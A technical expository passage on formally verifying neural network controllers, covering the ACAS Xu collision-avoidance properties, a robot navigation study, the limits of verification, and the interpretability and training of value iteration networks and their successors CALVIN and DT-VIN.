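Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to a prototype set of 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 ReLU units, and checked ten properties. The times below are totals for the networks on which Reluplex reached an answer.

| Situation and required output | Networks checked | Result | Time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 |
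| 2. Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 7.8 |
| 4. Slower intruder straight ahead, moving away: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
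| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away after "strong left": "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

The violation of property 8 was a real error. Reluplex found an input for which the network disagreed with the original table, confirming a discrepancy already seen in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Property 2 failed because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may prefer another turn even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues decided that this behaviour was acceptable, so the mistake was in the property itself, which a verifier can't detect.

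Property 7, the only one to time out completely, covers every distance, direction and speed that the network accepts, while each of the others covers a smaller part of that range. Rounding errors could also affect any of the proofs, because Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues monitored the error and corrected it when it grew too large, but they acknowledge that this doesn't strictly guarantee a correct result.

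### From one advisory to a whole encounter

A proof that the network gives the right advisory at one moment may provide very little evidence about whether the aircraft will collide. Property 3 covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost head-on, with one aircraft flying at 980 feet per second or more and the other at 960 or more, so they are less than a second apart. A strong turn would move the aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet in that time. Passing within 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision, so if the aircraft are at the same height, a system could satisfy property 3 and still have a near mid-air collision every time.

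*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) calls such properties "only sanity checks". To prove that an encounter ends safely, a verifier also needs a model of how the aircraft move. The verifier computes which advisories the network could give, then every position the aircraft could reach by following them, and repeats both steps for each second of the encounter. If the resulting set contains no near mid-air collision, the encounter is safe under that model. The set can include positions the aircraft could never reach, so a failed proof doesn't necessarily mean that a collision is possible.

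Julian and Kochenderfer studied two simplified systems inspired by ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu, and proved both safe under stated limits on how sharply the aircraft accelerate or turn. The horizontal version fixed the aircraft's speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second, and the analysis of the vertical version considered only intruders in level flight. When they relaxed the limits on movement, they found potentially unsafe encounters.

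The original ACAS Xu networks did worse. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tested them under very favorable conditions, with perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every advisory, and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. They started from every possible near mid-air collision and worked backwards one second at a time, keeping only the earlier positions from which the networks' advisories would have led there. If a path reached back to where the aircraft were still outside the system's range of about 60,000 feet, the networks had failed to prevent that collision despite advising from the start of the encounter.

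To make this feasible, Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. This makes the number of possible inputs finite again, much as in the table, so a computer can run the network on each one. They then made the rounding finer until they found collisions that also occurred with the original networks, without rounding. Katz and colleagues had proved six of the ten properties outright for these same networks.

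Compression may not have caused these collisions, since the table also allowed some near mid-air collisions in simulation. However, those simulations included sensor noise. Bak and Tran could prove the rounded version safe under tighter assumptions about the aircraft's own speed.

### VIA: bounding a ground robot's movements

Rounding works for ACAS Xu because it has few inputs. A robot with a laser scanner has many more. With 26 inputs and only ten values for each, there would be 10²⁶ combinations to test.

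In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a method called VIA to train a policy for a small wheeled robot by trial and error in simulation, and then calculate how much the robot's movements could change if its sensor readings were slightly wrong.

During training, each time step the robot spends within half a metre of an obstacle adds 1 to the run's cost. Many methods limit the average cost per run, but VIA limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which here is the average cost of the worst tenth of runs. If nine out of ten runs have a cost of 0 and the other has a cost of 20, the average is 2 but the CVaR is 20. That policy would meet a limit of 10 on the average but exceed the same limit on the CVaR.

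The policy network has 26 inputs, 20 of them laser distances, and outputs a forward speed and a turning speed. He and colleagues kept the network small, with hidden layers of 26 units each, so that they could analyse it with POLAR, which bounds the outputs of a neural network. POLAR represents each unit's value as a polynomial in the input errors plus a small interval that covers the polynomial's approximation error. This preserves much of the dependence between units that share an input, which plain interval bounds lost in the two-unit example.

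He and colleagues assumed that each input could be wrong by up to 0.01. For each position along a recorded run, POLAR computed guaranteed ranges for the robot's forward and turning speeds. In simulation these ranges were narrow, about 0.019 m/s for forward speed and 0.087 radians per second for turning. They took the lowest, middle and highest value of each speed, simulated all nine combinations for one control step, and counted the position as safe if the robot stayed more than 0.4 metres from every obstacle. The safety rate is the share of positions counted as safe.

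The proof covers only the ranges of the speeds. The collision check tests nine samples from those ranges, one step ahead, and He and colleagues state that it doesn't prove the robot safe over a whole run. If a reading is wrong by more than 0.01, the proof of the ranges no longer applies.

They compared VIA with six other methods in a simulated arena 10 metres square with eight cylindrical obstacles. They also ran 500 trials with VIA on a physical Clearpath Jackal robot in a laboratory with the same layout. In the table, TD3 is a standard learning method with no safety limit, and RCPO penalises the expected cost.

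| Policy | Reached goal (%) | Collided (%) | Safety rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, simulation | 76.7 | 15.0 | 98.4 |
| RCPO, simulation | 90.0 | 4.0 | 97.4 |
| VIA, simulation | 98.3 | 1.7 | 99.1 |
| VIA, physical robot | 90.0 | 8.0 | 99.2 |

VIA had the fewest collisions and the highest safety rate in simulation. RCPO had a lower average cost than VIA (1.17 against 1.52) but also a lower safety rate, and He and colleagues conclude that verification can reveal risks that average cost does not show. RCPO did collide more often than VIA, which supports their conclusion. But TD3 collided almost four times as often as RCPO and still had a higher safety rate, so the safety rate is a poor guide to collisions in general.

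The physical trials support the same conclusion. The collision rate rose from 1.7 to 8 per cent, or about 40 collisions in 500 trials, while the safety rate hardly changed. He and colleagues interpret the steady safety rate as a sign that the policy kept its margins on the real robot. It is at least as plausible that the safety rate doesn't capture what goes wrong on the robot. They mention sensor noise and motor delays, and the one-step check doesn't model delays. One bad moment in a long run is also enough to cause a collision. Even in the physical runs that ended in a collision, 91 per cent of positions counted as safe.

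### How far verification scales

POLAR took an average of 2.5 seconds per position, which is too slow to keep up with a moving robot, so VIA analyzes each run afterward. POLAR's approximation error also grows with network size, which is why He and colleagues name the small network as their method's main limitation.

The same limit appears throughout the field. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) survey methods for proving that learned robot policies meet a specification in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*. They report that many current tools handle only shallow or moderately deep feedforward networks with simple units such as ReLUs. In these networks, information passes straight from input to output. The most capable robot policies increasingly use transformers, the architecture behind language models, and diffusion models, which produce a movement by gradually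 refining random noise. Researchers have begun to adapt verification to these architectures, but Manganaris and colleagues say much more work is needed before it can handle the networks that real robots use.

The robot and its surroundings also limit what researchers can prove. Methods that follow every reachable position, as in the aircraft studies, need an accurate model of how the machine moves. According to the survey, they have succeeded mostly in small simulations of quadrotors, simplified cars and similar systems. Another approach, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, finds the positions from which a robot can stay safe under any disturbance within set limits. Its standard form divides the possible states into a grid, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the state. With 100 grid points per quantity, three quantities require a million points and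 six require a trillion.

Researchers can avoid the grid by training a second neural network to approximate the answer, but then they have to verify that network. The same problem affects neural barrier functions. A barrier function separates safe states from unsafe ones, and if a valid one exists, the robot can never cross from the safe side to the unsafe side. A neural network trained as a barrier function may violate the required conditions between its training examples, so researchers check it with a solver and retrain it on any counterexamples.

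Manganaris and colleagues expect progress to come from accepting weaker guarantees, such as a high probability of safety over a short period. Some designers instead verify only the smaller controller that follows the path produced by a large generative planner.

### Writing "do not hit a person" over camera pixels

Even with a much faster verifier, an engineer would still have to write down what to prove. This was fairly easy for ACAS Xu because every input is a meaningful quantity. For example, "the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away" is a range on one input. In a network that takes camera images, each input is only the brightness of one pixel, so the distance to a person can't be specified as a range on one input.

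To prove that a camera-driven robot never drives into anyone, an engineer would need a formula that defines the set of all images showing a person in the robot's path. A correct formula would itself be a perfect person detector, so the robot could use it instead of relying on the network to detect people.

Engineers can define a much smaller set, such as all images that differ from one photograph by at most 5 brightness levels out of 255 at any pixel. Katz and colleagues proved similar properties for ACAS Xu, showing that small changes around certain inputs could not alter the advisory. Tools already exist for convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) proposes another. But such a proof covers little more than faint noise. If a person in a dark coat (level 30) takes a small step sideways in front of a pale wall (level 200), the pixels at the edge of the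 coat change by 170 levels. The new image is far outside the proved set, although a viewer would see the same person in almost the same place.

The word "hit" is also a problem, because it refers to what happens after the network produces its output. A proof would have to connect the image to a motor command, the command to the robot's movement, and the movement to the next image, for as long as the robot is driving. It would also need assumptions about how people walk. Manganaris and colleagues describe a 2019 proof by Sun and colleagues that covers a whole loop like this for a simulated drone with lidar, moving in two dimensions. Lidar readings can be calculated from the positions of the walls with simple geometry, but no comparably simple formula gives the image of a crowded warehouse from every point on its floor.

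One way round this is to separate perception from planning. A detector estimates the person's position, and a verifier proves that the planner keeps clear of every position within, for example, 0.3 metres of the estimate. The property can then be stated in terms of a few meaningful numbers again. But the proof now depends on the detector detecting the person and estimating their position to within 0.3 metres, and the evidence for that has to come from tests.

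Another option is to judge the robot by its behaviour and ignore its inputs. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) expresses rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing quantities that change over time, such as "the distance to the nearest person is always more than one metre". A program then checks recorded runs against each rule and calculates by how much the robot kept or broke it. This works for any policy, however large, because it does not require access to the network. In tests on a racing game and a mobile robot, Sakano and colleagues used the results to adjust the rewards and retrain the policies, which raised the rate at which runs satisfied six rules by an average of 43.8 per cent. They call the method verification, but it examines only recorded runs.

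## The value iteration network of 2016

Unlike an end-to-end network, a value iteration network (VIN) computes a reward map and a value map, both laid out like the floor plan, before it chooses a movement. Tamar and colleagues added these maps to help the network plan on unfamiliar floor plans, not to make it easier to inspect. They found that ordinary convolutional networks, trained to copy shortest paths on one set of floor plans, did much worse on others. They concluded that such networks learn to react to layouts rather than to plan, so they designed layers that repeat the arithmetic of value iteration, using numbers learned in training.

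### Six steps from map to movement

In the main experiment, a simulated robot moves on a square grid with randomly placed obstacles and can go to any of the eight neighbouring cells. The network receives the robot's position and an image of the whole map, with one layer for the obstacles and another for the goal. It then processes these inputs in six steps.

1. A small convolutional network turns the image into a reward map with one number per cell. A convolution computes each cell's output from that cell and its neighbours, with the same weights everywhere.
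2. Another convolution combines the reward map with the current value map and gives every cell ten numbers, which play the part of action values.
3. The largest of the ten becomes the cell's new value.
4. The network repeats steps 2 and 3 K times with the same weights. K is 10 for a grid of 8 cells a side, 20 for 16 and 36 for 28.
5. The network picks out the ten numbers at the robot's own cell.
6. A final layer forms eight weighted sums of those ten numbers, one per direction, and converts them to probabilities. The robot takes the most probable direction.

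Steps 2 and 3 can be written as

$$Q_a(s) = \sum_{\delta} \Big[ W^R_a(\delta)\, R(s+\delta) + W^V_a(\delta)\, V(s+\delta) \Big], \qquad V_{\text{new}}(s) = \max_a Q_a(s)$$

where δ runs over the cell itself and its eight neighbours. The value weights W^V stand where value iteration has its discounted transition probabilities. The reward weights W^R are a separate set.

The network for this task has about 4,300 weights, excluding bias terms. The reward network holds 4,050 of them, the planning steps 180 and the final layer 80.

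The training data were 5,000 random maps with seven shortest paths on each. For each cell on a path, the network had to predict the direction of the next move. The data did not include the correct reward or value for any cell.

### The corridor as a layer

The three-cell corridor, with its goal G and moves that succeed four times in five, shows what one of these layers computes. Each action now needs only three value weights, for the cell on the left, the cell itself and the cell on the right. They are (0, 0.2, 0.8) for "move right" and (0.8, 0.2, 0) for "move left". The reward weights are (0, 1, 0) for both, and the reward map has −1 at A and B. Starting from the values 0, 0 and 10, the layer gives cell B

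$$Q_{\text{right}} = -1 + 0.2 \times 0 + 0.8 \times 10 = 7, \qquad Q_{\text{left}} = -1 + 0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 0 = -1$$

and the maximum is 7, exactly as in value iteration.

Value iteration kept cell G at 10 because the run ends there, but a VIN applies the same weights in every cell, so it recalculates G too and can raise its value too high. If the reward map has 8 at G and cells beyond the end of the corridor count as 0, the first layer returns 10 for G. But in the second layer, "move left" at G scores 8 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 7 = 15.6, because a robot that steps back to B can collect the goal reward again.

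| Sweep | Value iteration: A, B, G | VIN layers: A, B, G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1, 7, 10 | −1, 7, 10 |
| 2 | 4.4, 8.4, 10 | 4.4, 8.4, 15.6 |
| 3 | 6.6, 8.68, 10 | 6.6, 13.16, 17.84 |

The numbers in the right-hand column still rise towards the goal, so the robot would still go right. But B's 13.16 is no longer the reward a robot at B can expect, which is at most 8.75 in the real corridor.

Walls raise the same difficulty. Exact value iteration represents a wall through the transition probabilities, since a robot that pushes against one stays where it is. A VIN can't do this because its transitions are the same in every cell, and *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* (2024) adds that they are also the same for every map. It can only give the wall's cells a very low reward. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) points out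 that a VIN also can't penalise a particular crossing between two cells. If a delivery robot can drive down a kerb but not up it, the penalty has to go on one of the two cells, where it applies whichever way the robot enters.

### Results on unseen maps

Tamar and colleagues compared the VIN with two networks without planning layers, testing all three on new random maps. One was a plain network with five convolutional layers. The other was a fully convolutional network, a type designed to label every pixel of an image, and its first filter spanned the whole map. A run succeeded if the robot reached the goal without hitting an obstacle.

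| Cells a side | VIN (%) | Plain convolutional (%) | Fully convolutional (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.6 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| 16 | 99.3 | 87.6 | 88.3 |
| 28 | 97.0 | 74.2 | 76.6 |

The gap grows with the size of the map, as expected if the other networks had learned the easy stretches but not the whole route. The single-step errors support that explanation. On the largest maps, the VIN predicted the wrong direction 11 per cent of the time and the fully convolutional network only 9 per cent, yet the VIN succeeded far more often. If every wrong step had caused a run to fail, fewer than one in ten of the VIN's runs would have lasted 20 steps. Most of its errors must therefore have been harmless, such as taking another route of about the same length.

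The gap between the VIN and a convolutional network was even wider when they learned by trial and error instead of from shortest paths. On maps of 16 by 16 cells, the VIN reached the goal in 82.5 per cent of tests, while the convolutional network reached it in 33.1 per cent despite having twice as many training iterations.

These are good results for a learned planner, but exact value iteration would have solved every solvable map. Tamar and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they wanted to find out whether a network could learn to plan. Anyone who already had the obstacle map would be better off with exact value iteration, because the network failed 3 per cent of the time even with a perfect map and no sensor error.

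It is less clear which part of the design accounts for the network's success. Tamar and colleagues tried "untying" the weights, giving each of the K repetitions its own set. On the middle-sized maps, success fell from 99.3 to 95.6 per cent, and with a fifth of the training data it fell from 98.2 to 91.9. Reusing the same small set of weights evidently helps, especially when data are scarce.

In *Gated Path Planning Networks*, Lee, Parisotto and colleagues (2018) kept the VIN's repeated convolution but replaced the maximum over actions with an LSTM, a standard network component that carries a memory from one repetition to the next. On mazes of 15 cells a side with moves in four directions, the best version of their network found an optimal path from 99.2 per cent of cells, against 93.9 per cent for the best VIN. Its results also varied less between training runs. Lee and colleagues conclude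 that a good learned planner doesn't need the VIN's built-in structure. Keeping layers that look like value iteration lowered performance on these mazes, so the question is how much more readable those layers make the network.

### Mars images and the explicit pipeline

In the grid experiments, the input marked every obstacle. Tamar and colleagues also trained a VIN on overhead photographs of Mars, where it had to infer the obstacles from the image. They divided each photograph into a grid of 16 by 16 cells, each about 26 metres across, and counted a cell as an obstacle if it contained a slope of 10 degrees or more. The slopes came from elevation data that the network did not receive.

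The VIN succeeded on 84.8 per cent of test routes. A comparison pipeline used a separately trained network to classify each cell as obstacle or free ground, then computed the shortest path on the resulting obstacle map. It succeeded on 90.3 per cent of routes, which means it failed on about a third fewer than the VIN.

The comparison isn't purely between designs, because only the classifier had obstacle labels. The VIN had to infer from example paths which ground to avoid, so Tamar and colleagues reasonably call its result remarkable. But the example paths were shortest paths around the true obstacles, and computing them required the elevation data. Anyone who could produce the training paths in this experiment therefore also had access to the labels. The case for a VIN is stronger where the paths come from another source, such as recordings of a human driver, and nobody has labelled the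 ground.

These figures favour the explicit pipeline for a safety engineer who can get the labels, because it failed less often. Its errors are also easier to locate. The shortest-path step can't go wrong on a correct obstacle map, so an engineer can compare the classifier's output with the elevation data cell by cell and count the slopes it missed. A VIN's reward map has no correct version to compare it with, because whether a reward of −3 on a steep slope keeps the robot away depends on the other rewards and the learned weights.

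### What the maps leave out

The best evidence that people can read a VIN is a plot of the rewards it has learned. In the plot that Tamar and colleagues made for one of their grids, rewards were very low at the obstacles, very high at the goal and slightly negative everywhere else. The value map peaked at the goal and sloped towards it around the obstacles. Lee and colleagues plotted the rewards of a VIN trained on mazes and found the same pattern, which they describe as a workaround for the network's inability to represent walls.

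A VIN's maps can be hard to interpret. *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* describes a VIN controlling a robot that had to turn as well as move through a maze it could only partly see. Some of the higher values lay on obstacle cells, and the numbers in the reward map had no direct interpretation because a single map served every orientation and action. The robot ended up turning back and forth between two orientations.

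Even clear reward and value maps show only part of the calculation. The learned weights that connect them need not be probabilities, since they can be negative and need not sum to one. The weights for rewards can also imply different movements from the weights for values. Training does not push either set to match the robot's real movements, as long as the chosen directions are correct.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain why that can happen. They call two models value equivalent if, for a given set of policies and value functions, both produce the same updated values. Suppose three neighbouring cells have values of 4, 6 and 8. A model in which a move always ends in the middle cell gives an expected value of 6, and so does a model in which it ends in each outer cell half the time. A planner would do equally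 well with both, but an engineer who read the second model as a description of the robot would think its wheels were slipping badly.

Grimm and colleagues count the VIN among the methods that learn value-equivalent models. They also prove that the set of such models shrinks as one adds policies and value functions, until only the true model is left. The proof assumes that the network can represent the true model, which a VIN can't do for a map with walls, so it doesn't show that more varied training maps would push a VIN's weights towards the true model.

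The final layer can also make the robot move in a different direction from the one the value map suggests. The value map records only the largest of the ten numbers in each cell, while the final layer uses all ten, so two networks could have identical value maps and send the robot in different directions. The layer can also weight its inputs unevenly. Suppose that only two of the numbers matter, 4 for "left" and 6 for "right", and that the final layer doubles the first and leaves the second unchanged. The scores are then 8 and 6, and the robot turns left although the value map points right. In the actual network, the numbers have no fixed pairing with directions, since there are ten numbers and eight directions.

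An experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that the final layer can do much of the planning. In one type of maze, the robot could drive forwards or turn by 90 degrees. With 20 sweeps, exact value iteration on the true model found an optimal path from 85.1 per cent of starting states, while a VIN with the same number of sweeps found one from 97.8 per cent. A network that only imitated value iteration should not be able to beat it. The VIN probably did better because exact value iteration needs a sweep for every turn, whereas the learned planners in this study kept a map of positions only and left rotation to the final layer. Lee and colleagues examined the VIN's weights and rewards but could not tell why it did so well in these mazes.

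When the task is to steer continuously, the final stage is larger still. For a simulated particle pushed by horizontal and vertical forces, Tamar and colleagues passed a patch of 5 by 5 cells from the value map to a three-layer network, which chose the forces. On new maps, the particle finished an average of 0.35 from its target, compared with 0.59 when a convolutional network controlled it. But the value map is only an input to the three-layer network, which is as opaque as any other neural network.

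### The convergence guarantee and its conditions

Exact value iteration comes with a proof that its values settle on the right answer. Hansen (2012), in *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, sets out the conditions. With a discount factor γ below 1 and a finite set of states and actions, each sweep is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the largest error in the value map by at least the factor γ:

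$$\max_s |V_n(s) - V^*(s)| \;\le\; \gamma^n \max_s |V_0(s) - V^*(s)|$$

Here V\* is the optimal value. If γ is 0.9 and the first guess is wrong by up to 10, the error is at most about 1.2 after 20 sweeps. It falls below 0.1 after 44.

Without a discount, as in the corridor, the proof needs different conditions. A final state must end the run, and at least one policy must be certain to reach it eventually from every state. Any policy that might never reach it must have infinite cost from at least one state. The corridor meets these conditions because each move has a cost of 1, so the total for a robot that wanders forever is infinite. If the robot could wait in B at no cost, the last condition would fail. A mistaken starting value of 100 for B would then survive every sweep, since waiting would always seem to be worth 100. When the conditions hold, the values converge from any starting point,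 but Hansen notes that the proof doesn't establish how fast.

In both cases, the result is optimal only for the rewards and transition probabilities used to compute it. A VIN learns these in training, so at best it would find the optimal policy for the learned problem, which may differ from the real one.

A value iteration network (VIN) may stop before its values have converged, because it runs a fixed number of sweeps, K, while exact value iteration continues until convergence. Longer routes therefore need a larger K, as *Scaling up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation* (2022) observes. *Cognitive Mapping and Planning for Visual Navigation* (2017) calls the original design impractical for any long-range planning. Tamar and colleagues eased the problem by planning first on a map at half the resolution, which reduced K from 36 to 16 on the largest grids and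 raised success from 97 to 98.1 per cent. Later versions have thousands of layers.

A VIN's sweeps can also fail to be a contraction. They are certain to be one if, for each of the ten action values, the absolute sizes of its nine value weights add up to less than 1, but training doesn't enforce this. If the weights for one action were all positive and added up to 1.1, repeating that action's update 36 times could multiply a value by about 31. An inspector can check the condition because it involves only 90 numbers. Passing the check would show that the values settle, but they could still settle on incorrect values.

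A network that can represent exact value iteration may still fail to learn it. Lee and colleagues found this with a VIN variant that could represent walls properly because its weights depended on the map and could differ from cell to cell. On the four-direction mazes, the variant found optimal paths from 75.1 per cent of cells on average over seven training runs, compared with 85.8 per cent for the ordinary VIN and 94.2 per cent for exact value iteration limited to 20 sweeps.

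### Faults that inspection can and cannot reveal

An engineer who looks at a VIN's maps can catch several kinds of fault before the robot moves. If the reward network has overlooked a pallet, the pallet's cells have the same reward as open floor. If K is too small, the values far from the goal don't rise towards it. The engineer can also easily find a false peak, which is a cell other than the goal with a higher value than all its neighbours, and a program can search a grid of 784 cells for one almost instantly. *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* shows a VIN's robot stuck beside such a peak in a maze.

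The same paper reports a broader check of its VIN, which had trained on 4,000 mazes. In 24.6 per cent of cells, at least one move into a wall scored as high as some move into free space, or higher. The penalties on walls had therefore not made the forbidden moves clearly worse than the permitted ones. The paper calls this an unacceptably high chance of collision for a real robot, but that overstates the result. The robot takes only the highest-scoring move, so it still avoids the wall if any move into free space scores higher than every move into a wall.

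Penalties are easy to misread. Suppose wall cells have a reward of −20 and each ordinary step has a reward of −1. The wall appears as a solid dark line on a picture of the reward map, but a planner that maximises reward will drive through it if the way round is 25 steps longer. An engineer has to trace the route to notice this. If the walls were encoded in the transition probabilities, the planner could not drive through them, however long the detour. Constrained versions of the VIN restore that property by learning which moves are possible.

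An engineer can trace the routes of any network that plans on a grid by computing its move in every cell and following those moves from cell to cell. The VIN's maps also help the engineer find the cause of a bad route. If the robot drives into a pallet that has an ordinary reward, the reward network failed to detect the pallet and needs better training data. If the pallet's reward is low but the values still rise along a path through it, the penalty is too small. If both maps look right, the fault must be in the final layer. An end-to-end network offers no comparable way to locate the fault.

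Some faults are not visible in either map. The VIN takes the obstacle map and the robot's position as given, so an obstacle missing from the input will also be missing from the reward map. If drift has shifted the position estimate by one cell, the network uses the ten numbers that belong to the neighbouring cell and may steer a robot beside a wall into it. Two later designs, QMDP-Net and VI²N, plan with an uncertain position. Each pair of maps also covers only one floor plan and one goal. The network computes new maps for every delivery, so good maps on past deliveries don't prove that the next ones will be good.

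## Later value iteration planners: CALVIN and DT-VIN

A value iteration network cannot forbid a move into a wall, and it fails on long routes. Two later designs address these faults, one by restricting the network and the other by giving it more freedom. In *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners*, Ishida and Henriques present CALVIN (Collision Avoidance Long-term Value Iteration Network), which gives the network's numbers fixed meanings. In *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, Wang, Wu and colleagues present DT-VIN (dynamic transition value iteration network), which loosens the constraints on the network's transitions and adds thousands of layers.

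### How CALVIN represents a wall

The VIN's score for action a in cell s is

$$Q_a(s) = \sum_{\delta} \Big[ W^R_a(\delta)\, R(s+\delta) + W^V_a(\delta)\, V(s+\delta) \Big]$$

CALVIN replaces this with

$$Q_a(s) = \big(1 - A_a(s)\big)\, R_F + A_a(s) \sum_{\delta} P_a(\delta) \Big[ r_a(\delta) + \gamma V(s+\delta) \Big]$$

Here A_a(s) is the estimated probability that action a is possible in cell s, and R_F is a learned penalty for trying an impossible action. If the action is possible, P_a(δ) is the probability that it shifts the robot by δ, and r_a(δ) is the reward for that shift. P is the same in every cell, so A holds all the information about walls.

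Suppose the cell ahead is part of a thin wall beside the goal and has a value of 90, while the free cell on the left has a value of 60. Each move costs 1 and always succeeds, R_F is −10, and there is no discount. If CALVIN gives the forward move no chance of being possible, that move scores −10 regardless of the cell's value, and the robot goes left for a score of 59. If CALVIN wrongly gives the forward move a 0.8 chance of being possible, it scores 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 89 = 69.2, and the robot drives into the wall. The design therefore makes collisions less likely but still possible. CALVIN failed the check in 1.6 per cent of cells, compared with 24.6 per cent for the VIN.

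CALVIN also has a "done" action, which the robot must choose at the goal to end the run. Nothing follows this action, so it adds no future value. In the three-cell corridor, the VIN's layers raised the goal's value from 10 to 17.84. With CALVIN's equation, "done" is worth 10 at G, and stepping back towards B is worth at most −1 + 0.8 × 8.75 + 0.2 × 10 = 8. G therefore stays at 10, and the other cells get their correct values.

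The robot's choice is also easier to trace because CALVIN omits the VIN's final layer. CALVIN gives each real action one score, and the robot takes the action with the highest score.

Ishida and Henriques train CALVIN, like a VIN, on shortest paths from an A\* planner. They add a term to the training error that makes P match the movements along those paths, so an engineer can compare P with measurements of the robot. Without that term, the success rate in partly visible mazes fell from 92.2 to 8.3 per cent.

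The availability estimate A is based on weaker evidence. The network is trained to match the expert's choices, without labels for which moves would cause a collision. It could therefore treat a move as impossible when the expert avoided it for another reason. In the 3D mazes, for example, the expert planner penalized passing close to walls, so CALVIN may have learned to rule out some safe moves.

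### CALVIN in 2D and 3D mazes

Ishida and Henriques compared CALVIN with the VIN and with GPPN, the gated network of Lee and colleagues. The 2D mazes were 15 by 15 cells. The 3D mazes came from the MiniWorld simulator, which gave the planner a camera view and added noise to every movement and turn. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the target in unseen mazes.

| Task | VIN | GPPN | CALVIN |
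|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, whole maze visible | 77.5 | 96.6 | 99.7 |
| 2D, only nearby cells visible | 1.7 | 11.3 | 92.2 |
| 2D, robot turns in steps of 45 degrees | 15.2 | 28.5 | 93.7 |
| 3D, small maze | 90.3 | 91.3 | 97.7 |
| 3D, large maze | 41.2 | 33.3 | 69.2 |

Part of CALVIN's advantage in the second row comes from Ishida and Henriques giving more weight to training steps close to the target. A robot exploring a maze spends most of its time looking for the target, so about 90 per cent of the training examples came from before the target was in view. Without the weighting, CALVIN succeeded in only 48 per cent of runs. The VIN and GPPN failed in most runs with or without it.

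In the large 3D mazes, how the system built its map mattered more than the choice of planner. The Lattice PointNet stage uses each pixel's depth and the camera's position to place image features in the right map cell, and averages them over time. When an ordinary convolutional network replaced it, CALVIN's success rate was 8.6 per cent and the VIN's was 0.6 per cent. The Lattice PointNet needs the exact camera position, which the simulator supplied. Ishida and Henriques leave the effect of sensor drift to later work. They describe CALVIN as succeeding reliably in these mazes, although it missed the target in three runs out of ten.

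Ishida and Henriques call CALVIN's rewards and values "fully interpretable". CALVIN's equation supports that claim better than the VIN's does, but the maps become harder to read once the robot has to turn, because each cell then has eight values, one for each orientation. In one example, the network gave high rewards to a single orientation in unexplored cells, and high values spread from there. They found that averaging over the orientations gave a more intuitive picture. However, the robot acts on the separate values, so an average that looks sensible can hide a bad value at the robot's current orientation.

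### Recorded images from a real robot

The most realistic test of CALVIN used the Active Vision Dataset, which contains over 30,000 images that a robot took in 19 indoor environments, at points 30 cm apart and in steps of 30 degrees. Ishida and Henriques used these images to simulate new runs, so CALVIN did not drive a robot. When the planner chose to move forward, it received the image recorded at the next point.

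The images test whether a planner can handle real furniture and lighting. But every move ended exactly at a recorded point, nothing in the room changed during a run, and a bad decision couldn't damage anything.

The task was to find a soda bottle. In rooms from the training set, CALVIN succeeded in 70.3 per cent of runs, the VIN in 61.6 and GPPN in 50.6. In new rooms the rates were 47.6, 45.0 and 44.0 per cent. Ishida and Henriques accept that CALVIN's lead in new rooms is inconclusive, because its result had a standard deviation of 6 points and there were only three scenes. CALVIN failed in more than half of its runs in new rooms, though they describe it in their abstract as successful on this dataset.

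### Thousands of layers for long routes

CALVIN still needs at least 1,800 sweeps to plan a route of 1,800 steps, and each sweep is a layer of the network. Such deep networks are hard to train because the error signal must pass back through every layer. Over 5,000 layers, a 1 per cent loss at each layer would leave about 10⁻²² of the signal, while a 1 per cent gain at each layer would multiply it by about 4 × 10²¹.

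*Highway Value Iteration Networks* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows the problem in a 25-by-25 maze. A VIN with 30 layers succeeded much less often as the route got longer, while one with 300 layers was hard to train and performed poorly. The paper's design, Highway VIN, adds connections that skip layers and a module that explores alternative actions within the calculation, and it can be trained with about 300 layers.

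DT-VIN goes further by letting the transitions depend on the map:

$$V_{\text{new}}(s) = \max_a \sum_{\delta} T_a(s,\delta) \Big[ R(s+\delta) + V(s+\delta) \Big]$$

A convolutional layer computes T from the walls around each cell, so a cell beside a wall can have different transitions from one in the open. A softmax then makes the values of T positive and scales them to sum to one. When Wang, Wu and colleagues removed the softmax, the training signal exploded and the network failed on every task.

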